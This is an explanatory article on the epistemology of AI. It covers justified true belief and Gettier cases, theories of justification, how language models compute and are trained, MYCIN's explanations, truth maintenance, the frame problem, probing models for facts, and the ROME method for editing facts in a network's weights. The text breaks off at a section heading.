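# What AI systems can know and justify: representation, belief, knowledge and stated reasons

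## Knowledge, belief, justification, and how a language model computes

The epistemology of artificial intelligence is the study of whether AI systems know anything, what their knowledge would consist of, and how people could check it. It takes its concepts from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Its main subject today is the language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. Earlier AI programs often followed rules that people wrote, and an engineer could trace an answer back through those rules. A language model instead computes its answers by arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, so it is an open question whether a correct answer reflects knowledge, and another whether the explanation given with it is true.

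### Knowing that and knowing how

The word "know" covers several things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. She may also know Alyssa, and know how to ride a bicycle. Only the knowledge about Alyssa's being a musician is propositional knowledge. Its object is a proposition: what a declarative sentence says, which can be true or false. One proposition can have many wordings. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" express the same one, to take the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, and so an English speaker today can share a belief with Galileo. A belief is a state in which a system treats a proposition as true and lets it guide what the system does. The belief is true if the world is the way the proposition has it, and otherwise false. (What a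 state inside a machine would need in order to count as a belief is a matter of rival theories.)

Knowing how is an ability. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to state any truth about how she does it, and someone who has memorised a cycling manual may still fall off. Philosophers disagree about how closely knowing how is related to knowing that something is true. The distinction is useful for language models because nobody disputes that they can do a great deal. A model that writes grammatical English has an ability, but that ability alone does not establish that the model knows any proposition about grammar or any other subject.

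### Justified true belief

Much of the twentieth-century work on propositional knowledge started from one definition. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set it out in order to attack it. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

- P is true;
- S believes P;
- S's belief in P is justified.

Writers often trace the definition back to Plato, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disputes this and credits the definition's twentieth-century critics with first stating it clearly.

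The truth condition is the least controversial. Many people felt certain in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, and some would have said they knew it. She lost, so they did not know it. Truth also does not depend on anyone's ability to find out. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

The philosopher Colin Radford gave a well-known counterexample to the belief condition. Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, but he correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and gets most of the other questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers reply that Albert tacitly believes it, and others that he does not know it. A language model that answers history questions correctly while reporting low confidence would raise the same puzzle.

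The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses from knowledge. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he did not know it would. But having good reasons is not enough for knowledge. Suppose Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. Her belief is true and her evidence supports it, but she does not hold the belief because of that evidence. The basing relation connects a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. Most philosophers think knowledge requires a belief with the right basis, so on their view Ingrid does not know that the neighbourhood is dangerous.

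Gettier's argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief depends on two assumptions that are hard to give up. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one proposition, and accepts another because they deduced it from the first, they are justified in believing the other as well.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. So the claim he deduced is true, he believes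 it, and he is justified in believing it. All three conditions hold, but he does not know the claim, because it is true due to the coins in his own pocket, while his belief rests on a count of the coins in Jones's.

The obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false premise that Jones would get the job, but it does not rule out James's. James sees a robot dog in a field, which nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, and believes there is a dog in the field. His belief is true because a real dog is standing a few feet away, hidden from him, and it is justified by ordinary standards. He did not infer it from anything false, and arguably did not infer it at all, yet he is right only by luck. Philosophers have since proposed many other conditions, but none has won general acceptance.

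### Access to reasons, or a reliable process

Philosophers seeking a better definition disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is internal to the believer. The most common version requires the believer to have access to her reasons, by reflecting or by attending to her own mind. Other internalists don't require access and count everything in the believer's mental life as internal. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, held that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Their view is internalist because they also take a person's evidence to depend only on internal mental states.

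Externalists hold that facts outside the believer's perspective can matter too. The best-known externalist theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) offered the theory as an account of the standards people already apply. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or careful reasoning, which usually lead to true beliefs, but not when they come from wishful thinking, hunches or hasty generalisation, which often lead to false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs well above half but not necessarily at 100%, with no exact threshold. A conclusion reached by reasoning is justified only if the beliefs it was inferred from were also justified, since a valid inference doesn't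 make up for bad premises.

Neither theory of justification resolves Gettier's case. Smith can state his reasons, and he relied on testimony, counting and deduction, which are usually reliable. Some externalists therefore add another condition for knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Smith fails this test because, if he had had nine coins in his own pocket, the proposition would have been false and he would still have believed it.

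The standard objection to reliabilism is a story by Laurence BonJour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* reproduces. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects, but he has no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought Norman's belief was plainly unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. In another objection, a demon deceives people by giving them experiences exactly like ours. Their perception is wholly unreliable, but their beliefs seem no less justified than ours.

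Externalists cite chicken-sexers, who sort male chicks from female ones with great accuracy but cannot explain how, presumably because they respond to cues they are not conscious of. Some philosophers conclude that a person can know something without holding a justified belief about it. A language model that is nearly always right about capital cities, but has no access to the process that makes it right, is in much the same position as Norman or the chicken-sexer. Whether it knows the capitals depends largely on whether one accepts externalism, and more data on its accuracy will not settle that dispute.

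### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between neurons has a numerical weight. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sum and passes the output on. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the transformer, the usual kind of network, produces a continuation of a text.

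Take the prompt "The capital of Austria is". Software first cuts it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector, that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates the vector of every token with information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". By the last layer the vector at the end of the prompt depends on the whole prompt, and from it the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

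P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. For the Austrian prompt, the model might, for example, assign 0.95 to "Vienna" and 0.02 to "Salzburg". The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model therefore runs a hundred times to produce an answer of a hundred tokens.

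A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. Whatever a model retains about Austria between conversations must be in its weights. If a user pastes in a document about Austria, its contents affect the activations but not the weights.

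Training begins with random weights. In pre-training, developers run the network over text and code from the internet, often trillions of words, and have it predict each next token. A loss function measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Vienna" and the model gave it a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05; with a probability of 0.02, it is about 3.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example prompts with good responses, and then on alternative responses that people have ranked, favouring helpful, honest and harmless ones.

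Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot know or reason because it only predicts tokens. This inference ignores post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the model does. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but they do other things too. It is also unsafe to infer from a model's training that it does know or reason, because pre-training rewards a match with the text, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation. Models can therefore hallucinate, which means presenting a plausible false statement as fact. A model can say that Sydney is the capital of Australia as fluently as it says that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

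The most advanced models go through another stage of post-training, which teaches them to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next round, so it can solve problems that take more successive steps than a single pass through its layers allows. The chain of thought may help the model without being an accurate record of how it reached its answer, although it looks like one. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. In some of these experiments, models even did better after training on reasoning traces that made no sense.

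### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a user writes to a language model, "I think it's Vienna, but what is the capital of Austria?" The model outputs "Vienna" and adds that the federal government is based there. Both statements are true, but we can still ask what the model represents, whether that amounts to knowledge, and whether its account of its reasons is accurate.

Philosophers generally say that a model represents a fact, such as that Vienna is Austria's capital, only if activations inside the network carry that information and the model uses it. Changing those activations would then change the output in a way that makes sense. A correlation between the activations and the fact is not enough. The model might instead have learned only that the word "Vienna" tends to follow certain other words, as "cat" follows "Curiosity killed the".

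Whether a representation counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Some philosophers accept a weak sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. For example, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who answer "Vienna". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises and compares several competing definitions of knowledge for machines, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues for a form of tacit knowledge.

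The remaining question is faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation describes what caused the output. This is the basing relation applied to a machine. A model may explain its answer "Vienna" by stating that the city is the seat of government, which is a good reason for the answer but may have played no part in producing it.

One of the three can easily be present without the others. If the model was simply repeating the user's guess, its answer is true by luck, like William's, because it would have answered "Salzburg" to a user who guessed Salzburg. Its explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the guess. Yet the activations might have carried the correct capital all along, even in the conversation where the model answered "Salzburg". That would be latent knowledge, the usual name for information that a model holds internally and does not state in its output. Whether such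 information deserves the word "knowledge" is disputed.

A model with no hint to follow might get the capital right through a process that is reliable for nearly every country, but give the false explanation that it looked the capital up in an atlas. A reliabilist could still grant that it knows the capital. Conversely, a model might answer "Sydney" for Australia and explain that it chose the largest city. That explanation is faithful if an association between capitals and large cities did produce the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

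## Knowledge written down as sentences and rules

For several decades, most AI researchers wrote facts and rules in a formal language and gave the program a procedure for reasoning with them. This approach is known as explicit representation. A language model's knowledge of Austria, if it has any, is instead stored in weights that nobody wrote by hand.

### Telling a program what is true

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the "advice taker" that would hold a list of sentences and draw conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be statements of fact and others would be commands, which the program would carry out. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it works out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

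Programmers normally instruct a computer with a sequence of commands, which run fast and require no prior knowledge in the machine. McCarthy preferred statements of fact because a new one can combine with old ones to yield consequences that its author never listed. Their meaning also depends much less on their order, so an instructor could improve the program while knowing little about how it works inside. He thought a program could learn only what it could also be told. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", according to the *Discussion of the Paper*.

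Later systems separate the statements from the procedure that uses them. The statements make up the knowledge base, and the procedure is the inference engine. A tiny knowledge base might contain two facts and two rules:

- Vienna is the capital of Austria.
- Austria is in Europe.
- If X is the capital of Y, then X is in Y.
- If X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z.

The engine matches the first fact to the first rule, with Vienna for X and Austria for Y, and adds "Vienna is in Austria". The second rule then gives "Vienna is in Europe", which nobody entered. This is forward chaining, which starts from facts and derives what follows from them. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether Vienna is in Europe, looks for rules that could settle it, and treats their conditions as new questions. The engine contains no geographical knowledge, so it would work just as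 well on a knowledge base about diseases.

### Whether the sentences are the knowledge

In 1982 the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith stated the assumption behind this work precisely. Rapaport (2004) reproduces his statement in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. According to Smith's hypothesis, any intelligent machine contains structures that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally read them as propositions stating what the machine knows. Second, they help cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, through their form alone. Because only form affects the engine's behaviour, it would take the same steps if someone replaced "Vienna" with "X17" throughout the knowledge base above. A list of capitals taped to the outside of the computer meets only the first condition, because it has no effect on what the machine does.

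Smith's formulation covers every intelligent machine, including those that nobody programmed with sentences, so language models are a test of it. If they are intelligent, either something inside them plays the role of sentences or the hypothesis is false.

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, separated knowledge from the structures that hold it. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent to compute its behaviour from a principle of rationality. Under this principle, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. Someone who predicts that a friend will fix a car because he knows about cars is using this principle, without needing a theory of the friend's brain. Data structures belong to a lower level of description, which Newell called the symbol level. He argued that no finite structure could be the knowledge itself. A chess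 position is finite, but there is no limit to the facts about it that a good player might use, such as whether the queen could take a pawn if the bishop moved.

By this definition, an agent that holds a set of logical sentences knows everything that follows from them. No person knows that much, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. Newell accepted the counterexamples but replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone can find the bedroom in his own house, but poor for predicting what he will conclude from unfamiliar axioms. Newell also admitted that it sometimes yields no prediction. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must direct her lover either to a tiger or to marriage with her rival, and we cannot work out which door she chose even from a full account of what she knows and wants.

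Newell's definition does not require what the agent "knows" to be true or justified, so it is closer to what philosophers call belief. A language model can also satisfy it much more easily than Smith's hypothesis, because it depends on whether ascribing knowledge to the model predicts its behaviour, not on whether the model has sentences inside it.

*What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) lists five jobs that a representation, such as a set of written sentences and rules, has to do. It is a stand-in for things in the world, a commitment about what kinds of thing exist, and a partial theory of reasoning, since it determines which inferences are possible and which the system favours. It is also a medium for efficient computation and a language in which people express themselves. These jobs can conflict. For example, a language rich enough for a doctor to say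 what she means may be too slow to compute with. Because a stand-in always leaves something out, Davis and colleagues conclude that some wrong inferences are inevitable, even with a flawless inference engine.

### Recording the reasons for a belief

A program that acts on incomplete information has to make assumptions and sometimes retract them. If it stored only its conclusions, it could not determine which ones to retract when an assumption failed. Doyle (1979), in *A Truth Maintenance System*, solved this by storing the reasons as well. The inference engine sends each conclusion and the reasons for it to the truth maintenance system, which records them in a network. The system labels a proposition "in" if at least one recorded reason for it currently holds, and "out" if none does.

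A reason can include the absence of a belief, which makes default conclusions possible. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives their form as "unless there is evidence to the contrary, infer A". For example, a program that plans errands might have the rule that the library is open on Tuesdays unless there is evidence of a strike. The table shows the labels at the start and after two alternative changes.

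| Proposition | Recorded reason | At the start | If the user withdraws the day | If a strike notice arrives instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today is Tuesday | The user entered it | in | out | in |
| There is a strike | None until a notice arrives | out | out | in |
| The library is open | "Tuesday" is in, "strike" is out | in | out | out |
| Ana can return her book | "The library is open" is in | in | out | out |

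When the user withdraws Tuesday as the day, the system checks the propositions that depended on it. The only reason to believe the library is open relied partly on the day, so the system marks that conclusion "out", along with the conclusion about Ana's errand. "Out" means that the system no longer has a reason to believe a conclusion. It has not concluded that the library is closed. The system keeps the old records, so if the user re-enters Tuesday, both conclusions come back without any new reasoning.

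The same records help when the program runs into a contradiction. An ordinary search program goes back to its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, used the recorded reasons to find the assumptions a belief rests on, so the program could go straight back to one of them. He called this dependency-directed backtracking. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, added that the records are useful for constructing explanations.

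In philosophical terms, the system stores the basing relation. If a proposition has several good reasons, Doyle's program marks one as its current support, so an engineer can distinguish the reason on which the program holds a belief from others that merely favour it. For Ingrid, who ignored the evidence about her neighbourhood and trusted a black cat, the system would record the black cat as her reason. It would not flag that reason as a bad one, because it checks only whether recorded reasons still hold and leaves their quality to whoever wrote the rules. It also doesn't check anything against the world, so Doyle's later name, "reason maintenance", is more accurate than "truth maintenance".

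### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and their treatment. It was an expert system, a program meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN generated explanations of its reasoning.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, which in one consultation was to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 003 could help, but it required the organism's category. Rule 037 could supply that. It gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The program had already established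 every condition except the last, which no rule could settle, so it asked the doctor.

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question. MYCIN kept a "history tree" of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. To answer WHY, it went one step up this tree and replied that the information it had asked for would help determine the organism's category. It also printed Rule 037, listing the conditions already met separately from the one still to be determined. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN went up another step, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

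The HOW command traced a conclusion down the tree to the rule or answer that supported it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program gave Rule 027 as the source. That rule had given the conclusion a strength of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen, 0.2. When the doctor asked the same about the organism being gram-negative, the program displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

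These explanations were faithful because the explanation program translated the same rules that the inference engine had run, rather than composing a plausible story afterwards. The rules were built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template that the program used for the translation. If Rule 037 had been medically wrong, the explanation would have shown the error.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

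William Clancey discovered how little such an explanation could convey when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. His main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. If a student asked why a program had ruled out the drug for a six-year-old, the program could accurately cite this rule and the child's age. The student would still not know why tetracycline is harmful to children. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact.

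The omission matters for treatment as well as teaching. If a child has a potentially fatal infection that only tetracycline will cure, a doctor who knows that the rule against prescribing it is meant to protect children's teeth will prescribe it anyway. MYCIN lacked this knowledge, although it performed well in ordinary cases.

Clancey found other gaps of this kind. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, but MYCIN contained no statement that children are unlikely to be alcoholics. It also could not explain why it investigated one hypothesis before another, and often the only reason was the order in which someone had entered the rules. The strengths combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, so a doctor who read 0.8 as a probability would have misunderstood it.

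So an explanation can faithfully describe how a conclusion was reached without justifying it. People can also justify a rule with reasons they didn't use when they followed it. Clancey reports that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a justification so slowly and tentatively that it was clearly not what they had been thinking. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited that explanation, but the rule is sound.

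Clancey wrote down some of the reasons that MYCIN's rules left out. He built a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For example, it explained a rule about alcoholism by the fact that alcoholics tend to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, and have weakened defences. But any such explanation has to stop somewhere. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to how the drug binds to bone, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Where to stop depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. Clancey also doubted that a program should diagnose by following the causal story step by step, because doctors usually cannot observe most of the steps.

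Whether MYCIN's conclusions were justified depends on the theory of justification. For a reliabilist, it is enough that good rules and correct data usually led to true conclusions. An internalist who requires access to reasons will find that MYCIN's access goes back only one step. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to doubt that the program knew anything. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

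### The frame problem and the cost of writing rules

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. Suppose a robot's knowledge base records that a block is red and on the table, that the door is shut, and that moving a block to the shelf results in its being on the shelf. After moving the block, the robot can deduce that it is on the shelf, but not that it is still red or that the door is still shut, because nothing in the knowledge base rules out that the move changed those facts too. With 100 actions and 500 properties, listing every property that each action leaves unchanged could take up to 50,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial.

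Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that it is not enough to assume by default that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence of change. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We conclude that he dies, but the default equally allows a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man lived. Each story contains one unexplained change, so the default gives no grounds for preferring either. Later logicians found ways round this problem. In Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution, whoever writes the rules lists, for each property, all the actions that can change it. That works well in a world of blocks, but in a hospital nobody can be confident that the list is complete.

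The labour of writing the rules was a more ordinary obstacle. McCarthy had hoped that people could improve a program just by telling it things in any order, without studying its internals. But the people who wrote MYCIN's rules used the order of conditions to control what the program did, so anyone adding a rule needed to understand the others. When Clancey reorganised the knowledge base, he needed many hours with the original rule writers to work out what their rules were for. Rule writers also reused the term "significance" whenever it produced the right result, so it came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture.

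A knowledge base limited to one speciality also lacks what everyone knows. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) gives the example of a patient with cholera. MYCIN, which had no concept of death, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, but after decades of work and millions of statements it had not produced a program with ordinary common sense.

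### Joining a network to a written store

Language models learn much everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing rules, but they have no list of beliefs that people can inspect or correct. Some researchers therefore combine language models with explicit lists of beliefs. An early example is *BeliefBank*, by Nora Kassner, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues (2021), which stores a language model's answers as sentences, with the model's confidence in each.

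Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a swallow is a bird and yes when asked whether it is a fish, but the system has a constraint that nothing is both. A program called a solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty for breaking constraints and overturning confident answers. If the model gave "bird" higher confidence, the solver will normally mark "fish" as false. When someone later asks whether swallows have gills, the system puts relevant stored beliefs, such as "a swallow is a bird", before the question, which can change the model's answer without changing its weights. In tests on simple facts about animals and plants, the answers became more consistent and more accurate. The researchers still had to supply the constraints, which are easiest to write for a tidy domain like this one.

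More recent systems apply the idea to assistants that must remember earlier conversations. *Zep*, by Preston Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to extract facts from conversations and stores them as a network of people, things and relations, with dates. If a user who lived in Graz says that she has moved to Vienna, the system keeps the old fact and marks when it stopped being true. It also links each fact to the conversation it came from. This resembles truth maintenance, but Doyle's system uses a fixed procedure to determine what a change affects, while Zep uses a language model to detect conflicts between statements. The model can miss a conflict or report one that doesn't exist.

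Such a store can answer some HOW questions, as MYCIN did, by showing that a fact came from a particular conversation or that a constraint overturned an answer. But if BeliefBank contains "a swallow is a bird" only because the model's output was yes, the record gives no further reason, just as MYCIN's gave none beyond "You said so". The doctor using MYCIN could go back to the stained slide, whereas BeliefBank's record points to no comparable evidence for the model's answer.

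## Knowledge stored in a network's weights

A language model's weights together produce the answer "Vienna" when someone asks for the capital of Austria, but no single weight contains that fact. Similarly, a slide rule gives 6 for 2 × 3 because of how its marks are spaced, although nobody engraved "2 × 3 = 6" on it. Researchers could read facts directly from MYCIN's rules, but to find the facts a language model holds, they have to question it or intervene in its computations.

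### Filling in the blanks

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned database entries into sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if its most probable word for the blank was correct. The best model they tested was BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that predicts missing words anywhere in a sentence. On 34,039 facts from the online database Wikidata, it was right 32.3% of the time on average. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 1.4% on birth dates, which came from a separate set of facts.

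Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. His Italian-sounding name could be enough to produce that list. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, reports that BERT's answers can come from superficial cues in the wording, and that its accuracy drops steeply when someone adds a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt.

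Estimates of what a model knows also depend on how the prompts are worded. Petroni and colleagues used one sentence per relation and argued that this gave a lower bound, since another wording might have produced the right answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 wordings for 38 relations. A model that completes "*Homeland* originally aired on" with one television channel should complete "*Homeland* premiered on" with the same one. Even when choosing from a short list of candidates, BERT-large gave matching answers to two wordings only 61.1% of the time. It was right on the standard wording for 48.1% of facts, on at least one wording for 65.7%, and on every wording for 29.5%. The estimate of what it knows therefore more than doubles if one right answer is enough, rather than a right answer on every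 wording. Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases of those questions. They removed the randomness from the models' choice of words and checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because many gains and losses on individual questions offset each other. In the worst case, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across paraphrases for 23% of questions. The newest commercial model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so current models may do better.

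Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. This standard is lenient, since a guessing model gets another chance with each paraphrase. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) is stricter, requiring correct answers to two wordings before testing whether pressure makes a model abandon a fact.

### Layers that work as lookup tables

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward layer as well as attention. It processes the vector of each token separately, and these feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their arithmetic is almost that of a lookup table:

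FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the token's vector, each row of the matrix K is a "key", and the matching row of V is its "value". Multiplying x by a key gives a number that is large when the two are alike, and the function f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer multiplies each value by its key's resulting number and adds up the results. If one key matches with strength 2, another with strength 0.5 and the rest not at all, the output is twice the first key's value plus half the second's.

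Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, a graduate student examined the 25 passages that activated it most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern in each set. The pattern was often a word in the lower layers, such as "substitutes" at the end of the passage, and more often a subject in the upper layers, such as television shows.

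The values were harder to read. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's strongest passage only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any value, so the output was a mixture of values rather than an entry that someone could look up. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found these keys and values almost as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to split activations into more readable parts.

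### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first run, the researchers record every activation without changing anything. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activation carried information about the fact.

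They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes its name.

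To test this, they rewrote facts by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters one matrix W in one feed-forward layer and treats it as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k* is the average activation for the subject, such as the Space Needle. A search then finds a value v* that would make the model produce the new answer. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

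v* − Wk* is the desired output minus the current output. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the damage to other facts.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but an example with two shows how this works. Let the output (1, 0) mean Seattle and (0, 1) mean Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (1, 1). If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), it gives (1, 0), or Seattle, for both keys. The following edit moves the Space Needle to Paris.

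| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| C, the sum of kkᵀ over both keys | rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) |
| C⁻¹ | rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) |
| C⁻¹k* | (1, −1) |
| (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* | 1 |
| Λ | (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) |
| Change to W | rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| W′ | rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) |

Multiplying W′ by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the edited weights now map the Space Needle to Paris. Multiplying W′ by (1, 1) still gives (1, 0), so they still map the market to Seattle. Without C, the edit would have mapped the market to Paris too, because the two keys overlap. The change has "rank one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, (1, −1).

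The protection is incomplete. Suppose an aquarium in Seattle has the key (1, 0.5), which was not used to calculate C. Its output moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the output for Paris. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so some interference is hard to avoid.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements into GPT-2 XL, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically all of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

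### Whether a fact has an address

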